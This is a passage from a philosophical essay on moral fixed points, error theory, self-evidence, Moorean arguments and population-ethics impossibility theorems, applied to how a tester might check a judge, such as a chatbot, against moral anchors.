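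Ingram's other objection concerns the vice itself. He argues that ordinary narrow-mindedness, like that of someone who reads only one newspaper, would not be enough to make people resist their own strongest intuitions. That would take a dogmatic devotion to naturalism. But a dogmatic naturalist should defend naturalism wherever it is under threat, including in debates about consciousness, numbers and logic. Mackie more or less fits this description. He believed that empiricists could explain most such things, and that any they could not explain should be rejected along with objective values. An error theorist, however, doesn't have to be a naturalist about everything. She could find moral properties too strange to believe in and still hold that the felt quality of an experience, such as the smell of coffee, is nonnatural. Dogmatic naturalism could not explain why she rejects the fixed points.

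Kyriacou could accuse the error theorist of a narrower vice, such as dogmatism about metaethics. Ingram replies that she might be open-minded about every metaethical question that doesn't affect her own theory. If Kyriacou then accuses her of dogmatism about error theory alone, that only lets us predict that she will defend error theory, as any error theorist would. Error theorists could also say that nonnaturalists are the ones blinded by a theory.

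Ingram demands a lot when he asks for one vice that explains why every possible error theorist denies the fixed points. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau expect the explanation to vary from case to case, and different people may well miss the same truth for different reasons. Ingram's point about misconduct is harder to answer. Nobody can support the fixed points by saying that the error theorist has missed a truth without first showing that there is a truth to miss.

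Kyriacou's concession is more useful to a tester than his accusation. If error theorists recognise wrongdoing as readily as other people do, what they say in a seminar is poor evidence about their everyday moral judgment. Similarly, an accountant who believes that numbers don't exist may still be very good at preparing tax returns. Conversely, a psychopath who has memorised which acts people condemn could give all the right answers without possessing the concepts they involve. A tester who suspects that vice explains a judge's answer needs evidence of vice besides the answer itself, or she will attribute vice to anyone who disagrees with her.

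### The retreat to conditional fixed points

Ingram says that error theorists and nonnaturalists share moral concepts, but does not say what they thereby agree on. Evers and Streumer offer an answer, starting with the example of a Christian who thinks that God rewards benevolence. For her, this claim has framework status, because a faith that left it out would not be a form of Christianity. If framework status shows that a claim is a conceptual truth, she can conclude that the concepts of benevolence and divine reward guarantee that God rewards benevolence.

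This reasoning must be mistaken, because the claim that God rewards benevolence is true only if God exists, and Evers and Streumer assume that no concept guarantees God's existence. The concepts involved can guarantee at most that *if* God rewards anything, God rewards benevolence. An atheist can accept this conditional, and might even insist on it when correcting a student who misdescribes Christianity.

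Evers and Streumer argue that the same is true of wrongness. It is not a conceptual truth that anything is wrong. So the concepts involved in the fixed points can guarantee at most conditional claims like these:

- If anything is wrong, it is wrong to kill a fellow person for recreation.
- If anything is morally admirable, it is morally admirable to thank a benefactor who made a large sacrifice purely for others' sake.
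- If anything is a moral reason, there is some moral reason to help people in distress when helping is very easy and costs very little.

These are conditional fixed points. They explain why a code that permitted recreational killing would not look like a morality, so they account for the framework status of the original claims. Error theorists can accept them all, because none of them implies that anything is actually wrong or admirable, or that there are any moral reasons. Error theorists can also explain people's bewilderment. Olson thinks error theory is "emotionally difficult to accept", and that could make its denials bewildering whether or not they conflict with a conceptual truth.

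The difference between the two kinds of claim is easy to miss, because Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's own claim also has an "if" in it. Let *Kx* mean that *x* is a recreational killing and *Wx* mean that *x* is wrong. Leaving aside the restriction to beings like us in a world like ours, the two claims are:

- Original: necessarily, for every *x*, if *Kx* then *Wx*.
- Conditional: if there is some *y* such that *Wy*, then for every *x*, if *Kx* then *Wx*.

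Suppose again that Fred is killing someone for recreation. The original claim implies that his action is wrong, but the conditional claim implies this only if we add the premise that at least one thing is wrong. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau point out that their view does not make it a conceptual truth that there is a property of wrongness. This does not help error theorists, because people have killed for fun, and if every such killing is wrong, then some acts have been wrong.

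An obvious objection to Evers and Streumer is that "unmarried men are bachelors" is a conceptual truth without being weakened to "if anyone is a bachelor, unmarried men are bachelors", so it is unclear why the claim about killing needs weakening. They answer that the concepts of a bachelor and an unmarried man are the same, so a man's being unmarried is enough to make him a bachelor. But a kind act can occur whether or not God exists to reward it, so the claim about God needs its "if". They think the claim about killing needs one too, because a killing can be wrong only if wrongness is a feature that some acts really have, and a killing can be recreational whether or not that is so.

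Cuneo and Shafer-Landau have most reason to dispute that last step, as Evers and Streumer recognize. But if Evers and Streumer's argument succeeds, it damages the theory even for people who have no sympathy with error theory. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau wanted to explain, without relying on nonnatural facts, how recreational killing could be wrong. If concepts guarantee only the conditional claim, nonnaturalists need something else to make it true that Fred's action is wrong, and the obvious candidate is a nonnatural fact. Unless they can find an alternative, they must return to the more controversial view that the theory was meant to avoid.

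Testers lose less than one might expect by using the conditional fixed point, which says that if anything is wrong, recreational killing is. Nearly every judge thinks that something is wrong, and so must accept, given the conditional, that recreational killing is wrong too. A judge who condemns lying but not killing for fun shows that he doesn't grasp what "wrong" means. The conditional is also a fairer question than the original, because an error theorist can answer it correctly and so doesn't fail a test of moral understanding because of her views about metaphysics.

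However, a correct answer doesn't show that the judge tracks moral truth. An atheist who has studied Catholic doctrine can say which acts would be mortal sins, but that isn't evidence that there are any sins. Similarly, if the error theorists are right that nothing is wrong, a judge could accept every conditional fixed point, condemn every act on the list, and be mistaken in every condemnation. To treat the judge's condemnations as correct, the tester needs the further premise that something is wrong. That one premise is enough for all the conditionals about wrongness, but she needs similar premises for moral admirability and moral reasons. She may be quite certain that something is wrong, but if Evers and Streumer are right, that certainty doesn't come from the concept of wrongness alone.

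### The anti-moralist

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau could reject the comparison with God. Whether God exists does not depend on our concepts. But for wrongness to exist, there might only need to be acts with the right natural features, such as killings done for fun. In that case, the claim about killing would not need to be conditional.

Evers and Streumer answer with an imaginary anti-moralist. Instead of the concept of wrongness, she has a concept they call "wrong-anti", which plays the same part in her life that wrongness plays in ours. She tends to avoid acts she judges wrong-anti, and she blames people who ignore the fact that an act is wrong-anti. But she takes it to be a conceptual truth that it is wrong-anti to *stop* people from killing for recreation.

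We want to tell her that people should let wrongness guide their behaviour. She can reply that people should-anti let wrong-antiness guide it. If we call her irrational, she can call us irrational-anti, and she has a counterpart for any other normative word we try.

Most nonnaturalists think that facts about the world settle this dispute, because some acts really are wrong and no act really is wrong-anti. They can accept the anti-moralist's conditional claim that *if* anything is wrong-anti, it is wrong-anti to stop recreational killers, and still deny that anything is. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau can't say this if an act is wrong whenever the concept of wrongness exists and the act has the natural features the concept requires. By the same reasoning, an act is wrong-anti whenever the anti-moralist's concept exists and the act has the features it requires. Her supposed conceptual truth then looks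 as secure as ours. Evers and Streumer conclude that such a view no longer seems to be a form of moral realism, and that other nonnaturalists will not want it.

Realists have one way to resist that conclusion. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) discusses Sharon Street's similar argument about communities whose evaluative words pick out different properties. Street holds that no standard independent of both communities' attitudes determines whose sense of "good" is better. Timothy Williamson asks why that should prevent both communities from stating truths that do not depend on anyone's mind, and the *Comments* endorse his response. Likewise, perhaps we state truths about wrongness, the anti-moralist states truths about wrong-antiness, and neither set depends on what anyone thinks. This would save a kind of realism, but it wouldn't tell a person who understands both concepts which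 of them to live by.

In the same way, a tester might establish that a judge applies the concept of wrongness correctly, while an anti-moralist runs an equally careful test and certifies a judge who would obstruct the police. Neither tester can show from her own concepts alone that her judge is the better one to follow. To say that her judge is better, and not just better by her own standards, the first tester needs a reason to think that some acts really are wrong and none are wrong-anti. The ordinary nonnaturalist claims to have such a reason.

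### Reasons to care

Killoren raises a similar worry without inventing a rival concept. In *Why Care About Moral Fixed Points?* (2016), he takes up the old sceptical question of why anyone should be moral, and argues that the moral fixed points give us no reason to care about morality and are therefore normatively irrelevant. He counts this against the theory because it is very hard to believe that the wrongness of torture is irrelevant to what one should do.

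The rules of etiquette illustrate his point. Suppose it is part of the concept of rudeness that ignoring an outstretched hand is rude. Someone who fully understands this can still ask whether they have any reason to avoid being rude. If a concept also settles that recreational killing is wrong, they can still ask whether they have any reason to avoid doing wrong, and examining the concept more closely will not answer that. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau leave the question open. They fairly point out that moral realists of every kind face it, so it is no special reason to reject their version.

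Kyriacou tries to answer this question in *Moral Fixed Points, Rationality and the 'Why Be Moral?' Question*. He argues that, within the theory, moral fixed points are necessarily relevant to what rational agents should do, and that if they seem irrelevant to someone who sees that an act is wrong but asks "so what?", that person's rational agency has failed in some way.

As with error theorists, Kyriacou explains resistance by a failing in the person who resists, and a similar reply is available. The anti-moralist will agree that rational-anti agents necessarily care about what is wrong-anti, and will blame our indifference on a failure of rational-anti agency. Kyriacou argues from the standpoint of someone who already accepts the theory, and his answer may satisfy such a person, but it gives Killoren little reason to change his mind.

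Even so, Killoren's question exposes a gap in tests that only ask a judge which acts are wrong. A judge may classify acts perfectly yet give wrongness no weight when giving advice. For example, an adviser might agree that it is wrong to break a promise for convenience, then recommend moving the father into the care home he dreads, despite a promise not to, because it would be convenient. This adviser has made no mistake about the concept of wrongness. Testers can look for this by also asking what the judge would advise, since most people who consult a judge want advice.

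### Copp on grasping concepts

David Copp is a moral naturalist. He thinks that there are moral truths and that natural facts make them true, so his objections do not depend on sympathy for error theory. Before the theory appeared, he argued that claims like the fixed points are not conceptually necessary, partly because people can coherently deny them. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau replied that their view already allows a person to coherently deny a conceptual truth. Copp's 2018 chapter, *Are There Substantive Moral Conceptual Truths?*, attacks the theory itself.

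Critics have long asked how anyone could know about nonnatural moral properties, which nobody can see or touch. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau appeal instead to people's grasp of concepts, but one of Copp's objections is that the same difficulty returns, because they take concepts to be abstract too. *Moral Skepticism*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of the book in which the chapter appeared, reports that Copp asks what it is to "grasp" an abstract concept and, if people's beliefs about such concepts are true, why that is not just a coincidence. The reviewer, who is attracted to moral scepticism, calls the chapter "a devastating takedown".

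Cuneo and Shafer-Landau had anticipated part of this. They point out that people know that whatever is actual is possible, and nobody thinks that the fact causes the belief. Understanding the concepts seems to be enough to know this. They propose to take the best account of conceptual knowledge in general and apply it to morality. This reasonably answers someone who demands a causal explanation. It is less convincing if the best account is that people know bachelors are unmarried because they know how English speakers use "bachelor". That account involves no contact with abstract objects, and it would be hard to extend to the wrongness of killing, which is not supposed to depend on how anyone uses words.

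Copp also denies that the fixed points are conceptual truths, even if there is conceptual knowledge of this kind. According to Machuca, who edited the book, Copp has two reasons. The first is that error theory does not seem to be conceptually false, which fits what Ingram, and Evers and Streumer, say about error theorists. The second is that once Cuneo and Shafer-Landau add the qualifications they need to avoid bizarre counterexamples, it becomes clear that the claims are not conceptual truths.

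The example of a world in which murder victims regenerate suggests why the qualifications might matter. "Bachelors are unmarried" doesn't need the qualification "in a world such as ours", because no change in the laws of nature could produce a married bachelor. If the claim about killing does need it, then the wrongness of killing seems to depend on what killing does to people, such as ending their lives permanently. That looks like a moral discovery about death, and someone could fully understand the word "wrong" without having made it.

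Copp accepts that the fixed points are substantive moral claims. He denies that concepts guarantee them but, unlike the error theorist, does not deny that they are true. A tester who agrees with him can still use the wrongness of recreational killing as an anchor. But she can no longer say that a judge who rejects it must have misunderstood the word "wrong", and she needs another explanation of why she is entitled to be so sure.

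## Can a moral claim be beyond doubt without being a conceptual truth?

A tester who uses an anchor must know that it is true, but she need not know that a concept makes it true. Instrument makers used melting ice to mark thermometers long before anyone could explain why ice melts at a steady temperature. If Copp is right that recreational killing is wrong but that concepts do not guarantee it, the tester may still have another way of knowing that it is wrong. Philosophers have proposed several, and their proposals differ on how firmly she may hold on to an anchor when a judge rejects it.

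### Self-evidence

According to a long-standing view, some moral claims are self-evident, so people who consider them properly need no proof. W. D. Ross, who defended this view in *The Right and the Good* (1930), compared such claims to the axioms of mathematics. He thought that seeing their truth may take maturity and close attention, so they need not be obvious to everyone at first sight. Robert Audi, a contemporary philosopher who builds on Ross, defines self-evidence more exactly. A truth is self-evident if adequately understanding it is enough to justify believing it, and if anyone who believes it on the basis of that understanding knows it. This definition leaves open what makes the claim true, and it allows a person to understand a self-evident truth without believing it.

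One worry is that anyone can call a favourite opinion self-evident. Henry Sidgwick shared it. In *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, he warned that strong feeling and long habit can both make a rule look self-evident when it is not, and he set four tests for such claims: clarity, careful reflection, consistency and agreement. The tests are easier to follow when applied to an example, such as Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's claim that it is pro tanto wrong to break a promise on which someone is relying merely because keeping it is inconvenient.

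Sidgwick thought that the everyday rule about keeping promises fails the requirement of clarity, which demands precise terms. When people consider hard cases, they add that a promise does not bind if it was obtained by fraud, if circumstances have changed materially, or if keeping it would harm the person to whom it was made. With these exceptions, the rule no longer looks like an axiom. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's version does better because it covers only promises broken for convenience and, under it, the breach only counts against the act. "Inconvenient" is still vague, so a tester should pick a clear case, such as a man who promised to collect his neighbour from hospital but stays at home to watch football on television.

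Reflection is meant to separate insight from habit, feeling and deference to authority. The tester can ask whether she is troubled that the neighbour is stranded outside the hospital, or only by the imagined embarrassment of being thought unreliable. If the act still seems wrong when she supposes that nobody will find out, embarrassment isn't the explanation. Habit is harder to rule out, because she can't find out how the act would seem to her if she had grown up in another family.

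Consistency requires that claims accepted as self-evident do not contradict one another. "Always keep your promises" and "always help the injured" collide when the driver on his way to the airport meets a bleeding stranger. The pro tanto versions don't, since both considerations can count at once. (Sidgwick had more trouble with his own principles, and never reconciled the claims of self-interest with those of everyone's happiness.)

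Agreement matters because, if two people disagree about such a claim, at least one of them has made a mistake. Sidgwick held that neither should stay confident without more reason to suspect an error in the other's thinking than in their own. The claim about promises probably passes the test of agreement. Error theorists reject it, but they reject every other moral claim too, for reasons that aren't specific to promises.

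This last test is a problem for anyone using self-evident claims as anchors, because a judge who rejects an anchor is one more person who disagrees with it. If the tester treats him as her equal, his answer should lower her confidence in the anchor. If she discounts him because he got the anchor wrong, she has assumed what she was trying to find out. Sidgwick's condition suggests looking for some other reason to suspect the judge, such as a contradiction elsewhere in his answers or a failure to follow the story. She can also point out that he is one dissenter against many careful people.

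Audi could say instead that the judge doesn't adequately understand the claim. Without independent evidence of this, the reply has the same weakness as Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's charge of conceptual deficiency. A tester can therefore know a self-evident anchor without proof, but she can be wrong about whether a particular claim is one.

### Boghossian's doubt about understanding

Ross, Audi, and Cuneo and Shafer-Landau all expect understanding to largely explain how people can know basic moral claims. Paul Boghossian once argued that grasping the logical word "if" helps to explain why people are entitled to reason with it. But in *Debating the A Priori* (2020), his book-length exchange with Timothy Williamson, he argues that understanding cannot do the same for basic normative principles, meaning principles about what people ought to do or believe. He takes these principles to be synthetic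 a priori. A claim is a priori if people can know it without relying on observation, and synthetic if the concepts in it do not settle whether it is true.

Boghossian's case draws on Moore's open question. Someone can understand every term in a substantive normative principle and still sensibly wonder whether it is true. If so, understanding the principle does not by itself justify believing it. Yet people seem justified in believing some such principles without relying on observation. Boghossian concludes that they must rely on intuition, a state in which a claim strikes a person as true when she considers it, much as a straight stick in water looks bent to her.

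Audi has a good answer to the first part of this. A sensible person can hesitate over a claim even when understanding it would justify her in believing it. In one of his examples, many people have to stop and think before they see that if there had never been any siblings, there would never have been any first cousins, but they need no further evidence. Boghossian's view is stronger when we ask what this thinking involves. People work out that a first cousin is the child of a parent's sibling. Nobody has produced a comparable series of steps from the concepts of torture and fun to the concept of wrongness, and Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's own chain of concepts fell well short of one.

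The appeal to intuition is more open to objection. Williamson writes that when he considers a philosophical example, he finds in himself only an inclination to believe something. An inclination to believe a claim does not seem to be evidence for it. Defenders of intuition reply that a person can have an intuition without being inclined to believe it. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host opens another to reveal a goat and offers the chance to switch. Many people who know that switching doubles the chance of winning still have the intuition that it makes no difference. But this example also shows that a vivid intuition can be false, which revives Cummins's complaint that nobody has calibrated intuitions.

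If Boghossian is right, a judge can understand an anchor perfectly and still reject it because it does not seem true to him. Similarly, a colour-blind person may use the word "red" correctly in most conversations because he has learned what other people call red. Error theorists differ from this judge because the anchor does seem true to them, but they discount that impression. To tell the two apart, a tester should ask the judge how the case seems to him as well as what he concludes about it.

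### Surer than any argument against it

The tester may be more certain that torture for fun is wrong than she is of any theory about how she knows it. G. E. Moore built a famous argument on certainty of this kind. To prove that there is a world outside the mind, he held up one hand and then the other. McPherson (2009), in *Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism*, sets out the moral counterpart:

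1. If error theory is true, torturing innocent children just for fun is not wrong.
2. Torturing innocent children just for fun is wrong.
3. So error theory is false.

Moore himself never argued like this in ethics. The argument can look like cheating, because an error theorist will reject premise 2. Sampson replies in *Moorean Arguments Against the Error Theory* that a Moorean argument is meant to make us compare premises. Zeno, for example, argued that nothing moves, since anything that moved would have to complete infinitely many tasks. Most people cannot say which of his premises is false, but they reasonably think it much more likely that one of them is false than that no car has ever moved.

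Sampson makes the same comparison with Olson's argument for error theory. Olson holds that moral facts would have to favour certain acts regardless of what anyone wants, and that this kind of favouring is too strange to believe in. He treats its strangeness as bedrock and can give no further argument for it. Sampson compares these two claims with the claim that it is pro tanto wrong to stab someone for interrupting you. Nearly everyone accepts that claim, while philosophers are deeply divided over both of Olson's. Sampson adds that the comparison concerns how much confidence the claims deserve, not how much people happen to have.

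McPherson doubts that people can tell how well supported a claim is from how confident they are in it. A believer in astrology might be so confident that no new information would change his mind, but his confidence would still be no defence of astrology. To decide when common sense should win, McPherson proposes five rough indicators of how well supported a claim is. They support Moore's claim that he has hands much more clearly than they support the claim about torture.

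| Indicator | "I have hands", against doubt about the external world | "Torturing children for fun is wrong", against error theory |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Very high | Very high |
| Support for the sceptical view outside philosophy | Hardly any | Some, as ethics teachers learn from their students |
| Beliefs that would have to change | Nearly all beliefs about the world | Moral beliefs |
| Threat to trusted methods such as perception and science | Severe | Slight |
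| Credible explanations of the belief that would discredit it | Few | Many |

Two other cases from McPherson suggest how much these differences matter. In the first, a man hears that bricks are mostly empty space, knocks on one, declares it solid, and concludes that physics is mistaken. His argument has the same form as Moore's, and it fails. The second case concerns philosophers who think that only partless particles exist. It does not seem to McPherson an adequate answer to their arguments to point out that this table exists and that its legs come off. These philosophers can replace each belief about a table with a belief about particles arranged like a table, and leave people's other beliefs largely unchanged. McPherson thinks the moral argument is more like the table argument than like Moore's argument about hands. He concedes that anyone who finds the table argument convincing should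 be more hopeful about the moral one.

McPherson worries most about debunking explanations, the last row of the table. A debunking explanation accounts for why a claim seems well supported in a way that gives people reason to stop relying on that appearance. People have offered many such explanations for moral beliefs. Disgust can sway people's judgments, and a union leader promoted to management may find that his values have changed with his job. Mackie thought that moral codes reflect ways of life, and he could explain universal agreement about torture by what all human ways of life have in common. McPherson claims only that there are enough credible explanations to lower our confidence, not that they are correct.

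Some of these explanations threaten the anchors much less than they threaten other moral beliefs. A promotion may explain why someone changed his mind about strikes, but it hardly explains why managers and strikers both condemn torturing children. Mackie's explanation does threaten the anchors, and so does a suggestion that McPherson makes in a footnote. He is sometimes tempted to think that what he is really sure of is that torturing children is wrong *rather than okay*, or that it is wrong *if anything is*. Error theorists need not call torture okay, because they can deny that anything is morally permissible as well as that anything is wrong. The claim that torturing children is wrong if anything is wrong is a conditional fixed point, which McPherson reaches by examining his own confidence instead of the concept of wrongness.

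Olson also offers a debunking explanation. Natural selection favoured people who kept agreements and looked after their children, and moral thinking helped to enforce such behaviour, so moral claims would seem credible to us whether or not they were true. Sampson replies that philosophers are deadlocked over whether such evolutionary arguments succeed. The dispute is largely about whether a realist may assume any moral claim, such as that pain is bad, when explaining how evolution could have left people with reliable moral beliefs. Sampson thinks a premise this disputed cannot outweigh the much greater initial credibility of the claim about stabbing.

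Dogramaci (2021), in *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*, questions another premise of the evolutionary argument. Debunkers imagine creatures who evolved to praise infanticide, and infer that we were lucky if evolution gave us the true beliefs and them the false ones. This assumes that the creatures disagree with us, but if they think with a different concept, they may not be contradicting us. Dogramaci's point helps protect the belief that torture is wrong, but like the case of the anti-moralist, it leaves open which concept people should live by.

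Scarfone argues in *Using and Abusing Moorean Arguments* that "some things are wrong" has the benefit of the doubt only until someone gives a reason to distrust it. A defence lawyer may likewise start from the presumption that her client is innocent, but she cannot answer the prosecution's evidence by repeating it. Once the moral claim is challenged, it needs support that addresses the challenge. Sampson partly provides this by weighing the debunking arguments as well as the arguments for error theory. He considers the claim about stabbing credible because the intuition that it is true is clear and strong, and because few people dispute it. He offers no general theory of credibility and thinks he does not need one, because any sensible theory would have to count such claims among the clearest examples of credible claims.

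The tester can use a Moorean anchor without such a theory too. If a judge rejects the anchor and gives no reason, she has only his dissent to weigh against it. If he offers an argument, she has to decide whether his premises are more plausible than the anchor, and she may find that an argument undermines the anchor as physics undermined the belief that bricks are solid. The comparison will also be closer for some anchors than for others. For example, an abstract argument could much more easily outweigh the claim that other people's interests sometimes matter more than one's own.

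### Certainty without knowledge

Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that Moore had noticed something important but was wrong to call it knowledge. In *On Certainty*, he objects that people say "I know" when they are ready to give grounds, and Moore could offer no grounds for believing he had hands that were more certain than the belief itself. Wittgenstein concluded that people rely on convictions like this one when they check, doubt or prove anything else.

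*If Killing Isn't Wrong, Then Nothing Is* (Pleasants 2015) applies the idea to ethics. Pleasants holds that the wrongness of killing an innocent and non-threatening person, without some special excuse or justification, is a basic moral certainty. Outside a philosophical discussion, nobody can sensibly assert it, justify it or question it. If a dinner guest announced that it is wrong to kill people, the others would worry about why he had said so. Pleasants finds philosophers' explanations of the wrongness of killing almost as odd. Some say that killing deprives the victim of a valuable future, and others say that it totally and permanently disables him. Pleasants agrees that killing does these things, but he finds the explanations comically inadequate to its gravity and reports that audiences tend to laugh when he reads them out.

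If he is right, an ordinary test of anchors is peculiar, because the judge has to affirm something people normally have no occasion to say. A judge who answers "What sort of question is that?" may show certainty more clearly than one who lists reasons. A practical task would be a better test. The tester could ask for a plan to reduce the cost of her father's care and see whether the judge ever treats neglecting him as an option.

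The main objections to Pleasants come from philosophers who accept Wittgenstein's account of everyday certainties but deny that it carries over to morality. Stefan Rummens points out that a murderer can break a moral rule he accepts, whereas nobody who is certain that people lack wings can fly out of a window. Pleasants answers that a person can jump and flap his arms, and will suffer for it, just as the murderer may suffer guilt and punishment. He adds that moral certainty concerns what people should not do rather than what they cannot do. This seems right, since murderers often know that murder is wrong.

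Robert Brice's objection is harder to meet. He doubts that societies share any certainty about killing innocent people, because what counts as "innocent", or as a "person", varies so much between them. Pleasants replies that every society is certain that killing is wrong, and that societies differ over the exceptions. He thinks that even the citizens of Nazi Germany kept this certainty, but learned not to apply it to whole groups whom they came to regard as threatening non-persons. As evidence that people keep the certainty even when they think a killing is justified, he cites the visceral reactions of Himmler and Eichmann to mass killings that they believed to be right. But revulsion is weak evidence of a moral conviction, since medical students may feel sick at their first dissection without thinking it wrong.

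Pleasants can therefore keep the certainty universal, but only by letting it coexist with almost any list of exceptions. In this respect, the slaveholder who could pass a carefully worded test is not unusual. A tester who relies on Pleasants also has to ask about the exceptions, which are not basic certainties. In *Problems in Pleasants' Wittgensteinian Idea of Basic Moral Certainties*, Fairhurst uses two cases of euthanasia to argue that people can meaningfully doubt whether killing an innocent human being is wrong. A published reply, *Why Natural Moral Certainties Exist*, defends the view that no reasonable moral agent can doubt such certainties. That defence needs a way to identify reasonable agents without relying on whether they share the certainties.

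Using these certainties as known answers raises a further difficulty, because Pleasants himself says that nobody can know them in the first person. In *Animal in Epistemology*, Moyal-Sharrock attributes to Wittgenstein the stronger view that basic certainties in general are neither true nor false, because they are the ground on which people establish truths. Annalisa Coliva, another interpreter of Wittgenstein, thinks it "extremely weird" to deny that "Here is my hand" is true when the hand is in plain view, according to *On Coliva's Judgmental Hinges*. A follower of Wittgenstein could answer her by calling the certainties true but groundless. The test would then have correct answers again, but the tester still couldn't give a reason why they are correct.

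On the stronger view, the anchors resemble the metal bar in Paris that once defined the metre. Wittgenstein remarked that one could say neither that the bar was a metre long nor that it was not. The bar was still useful for checking rulers, but the check showed only that a ruler agreed with the bar. Similarly, testing a judge against basic moral certainties would show that the judge shares in the tester's practice of moral judgment. That is worth knowing for many purposes, but it does not show that the judge has got anything right.

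### From concepts to the nature of acts

*The Moral Universe* (2024) seeks the source of the fixed points in the essences of acts, not in human practice. Bengson and colleagues hold that the moral status of some kinds of act is part of what those acts are. This view could have replaced the 2014 theory, but they use it to extend that theory. One chapter defends the fixed points as conceptual truths and includes sections on framework status and the nihilist's conceptual deficiency, as well as one called "A plea for humility".

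The larger change is that the book's view includes essential moral facts as well as truths, whereas Evers and Streumer described the 2014 view as one with nonnatural moral truths but no nonnatural moral facts. Its authors accept the label "heavyweight" for their realism. They also try to explain the fixed points, while the earlier paper said only that they might follow from something deeper. Their explanation relies on what they call the Principle of Befittingness, which concerns whether people treat things of moral worth, such as someone's well-being, in a way that befits them. Presumably, humiliating a patient for fun is wrong because it is not a fitting way to treat him. The book also discusses why anyone should prefer morality to "schmorality", a question the paper had set aside.

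Facts about essence would give Cuneo and Shafer-Landau a better answer to the anti-moralist. They could say that killing for fun is wrong by its nature, and that stopping a killer is not by its nature wrong-anti, whatever the anti-moralist's concept implies. But this is the more controversial kind of nonnaturalism that Evers and Streumer said Cuneo and Shafer-Landau might have to return to.

A critic will object that one can fully describe recreational killing without mentioning wrongness. The police can establish that Fred killed someone for fun, and their description of the act seems complete. Defenders of essences can reply that people often recognise a thing without knowing its whole nature, as they recognised water for millennia before anyone learned what it is made of. But the comparison is limited, because chemists discovered water's composition by experiment, and no experiment reveals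 that an act is wrong.

The tester therefore still needs an account of how people know moral essences. Bengson and colleagues leave such questions mainly to a companion volume, *Grasping Morality*, which Cuneo (2024) listed as forthcoming that August. They also say that they aim to build a theory, and they draw no conclusion about whether it is better than its rivals. If the theory is true, its anchors are necessary truths about the acts themselves, and a judge who rejects one is mistaken whatever his community thinks. But to identify those anchors, the tester has to rely on understanding, intuition or a Moorean comparison.

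### What a failing judge lacks

Suppose a chatbot tells the woman that care-home staff would do nothing wrong by mocking her father for fun. What she should do next depends on what she thinks has gone wrong.

Audi would suspect a failure of understanding, as would Cuneo and Shafer-Landau, both in 2014 and in the later book. She could then ask the chatbot what makes other acts wrong, and check whether it has understood that her father can hear the staff and feel ashamed. If it misread the story, a clearer description may correct its answer. If it understands the story and still gives the same answer, she has reason to distrust every verdict that uses the word "wrong", including those about the care home.

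For Boghossian and the Mooreans, the chatbot may understand the question but lack evidence or be handling it badly, so she should ask for its reasons. A judge persuaded by one bad argument for error theory may still predict well which acts other people would condemn. It is more worrying if the mockery never seemed wrong to the judge, because the judge then lacks the impressions she hoped to use in harder cases.

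Pleasants would not expect reasons to help. He thinks someone who needs an argument against tormenting the helpless is not yet taking part in moral discussion, and no argument within that discussion can bring them into it. The woman can stop consulting such a judge at once. But if basic certainties are neither true nor false, she can say only that the judge does not share the practice in which she wanted advice, not that his answer was false.

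## Can moral claims that seem certain contradict one another?

A tester will probably check her anchors one at a time, so she may miss a contradiction among claims that each look certain. Suppose a witness says that Ann is taller than Ben, that Ben is taller than Carl, and that Carl is taller than Ann. Any two of these statements could be true, but not all three. If a set of anchors is inconsistent in this way, at least one of them is false, and a judge who agrees with every anchor will get a perfect score despite having made a mistake.

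### Sidgwick's two principles

Henry Sidgwick made consistency one of his tests for self-evident claims, but two principles he considered equally self-evident failed it. These were rational egoism, the principle that each person ought to seek their own greatest happiness, and utilitarianism, the principle that each person ought to seek the greatest happiness of everyone. Philosophers call this conflict the dualism of practical reason.

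The principles conflict whenever doing good leaves someone worse off. A nurse who stays in a city during an epidemic may save dozens of patients and die of the disease herself. A utilitarian will say she ought to stay, and an egoist will say she ought to leave. The conflict would disappear if something, such as God's justice in an afterlife, always made up for such sacrifices, but Sidgwick did not think he could prove that anything does. In 1874 he wrote that without a way to overcome the contradiction, "the whole system must fall to the ground". Cowie (2022) quotes this warning in *A New Argument for Moral Error Theory* and builds a similar argument.

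Sidgwick's own pair poses little threat to a list of anchors, because a tester can leave egoism out. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's list already includes the claim that other people's interests sometimes matter more than one's own, which egoists reject. Cowie therefore looks for claims that are harder to give up.

### Five conditions that cannot all hold

He finds them in population ethics, which compares populations that differ in how many people they contain and how well those people live. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, proves that no ranking of populations can satisfy five conditions that each look undeniable. This is the sixth of his impossibility theorems, and the one he considers strongest. In plain words, and other things being equal, the conditions are:

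- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is equally well off and better off than anyone in the other, then that population is better.
- General Non-Extreme Priority: a slight gain for one person cannot outweigh every possible benefit to others. If enough people would have very good lives instead of lives barely worth living, it is at least as good to benefit them.
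- Non-Elitism: it is not worse to make one well-off person slightly worse off if this lifts enough worse-off people to that person's new level.
- Weak Non-Sadism: there is some number of bad lives such that adding any number of people with lives worth living is at least as good as adding those bad lives.
- Weak Quality Addition: adding enough people with excellent lives is at least as good as adding a certain number of people with awful lives along with any number whose lives are barely worth living.

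To illustrate Egalitarian Dominance, suppose two islands have 1,000 inhabitants each and we can score how well each person's life goes. Everyone on the first island scores 60, and scores on the second range from 20 to 50. The condition implies that things are better on the first island, which seems hard to deny.

The contradiction comes from comparing four populations. Levels 1, 2 and 3 are all lives barely worth living, with level 3 slightly the best.

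| Population | Who is in it |
|---|---|
| Crowd | A vast number of people, all at level 3 |
| Mixed | Some people with excellent lives and some at level 3 |
| Harsh | More people with excellent lives, and some with awful lives |
| Lower Crowd | As many people as in Crowd, but at levels 1 and 2 |

The proof then runs in a circle:

1. Mixed is at least as good as Crowd. This follows mainly from Weak Quality Addition, which favours adding excellent lives over adding a vast number of poor ones.
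2. Harsh is at least as good as Mixed. By General Non-Extreme Priority, used many times, some people's rise from level 3 to excellent lives makes up for others' sinking, one slight step at a time, from level 3 to awful lives.
3. Lower Crowd is at least as good as Harsh. Weak Non-Sadism lets us replace the awful lives with a vast number at level 1. Non-Elitism, also used many times, then lets us bring the excellent lives down to level 2 while lifting enough other people up to it.
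4. Crowd is better than Lower Crowd, by Egalitarian Dominance.

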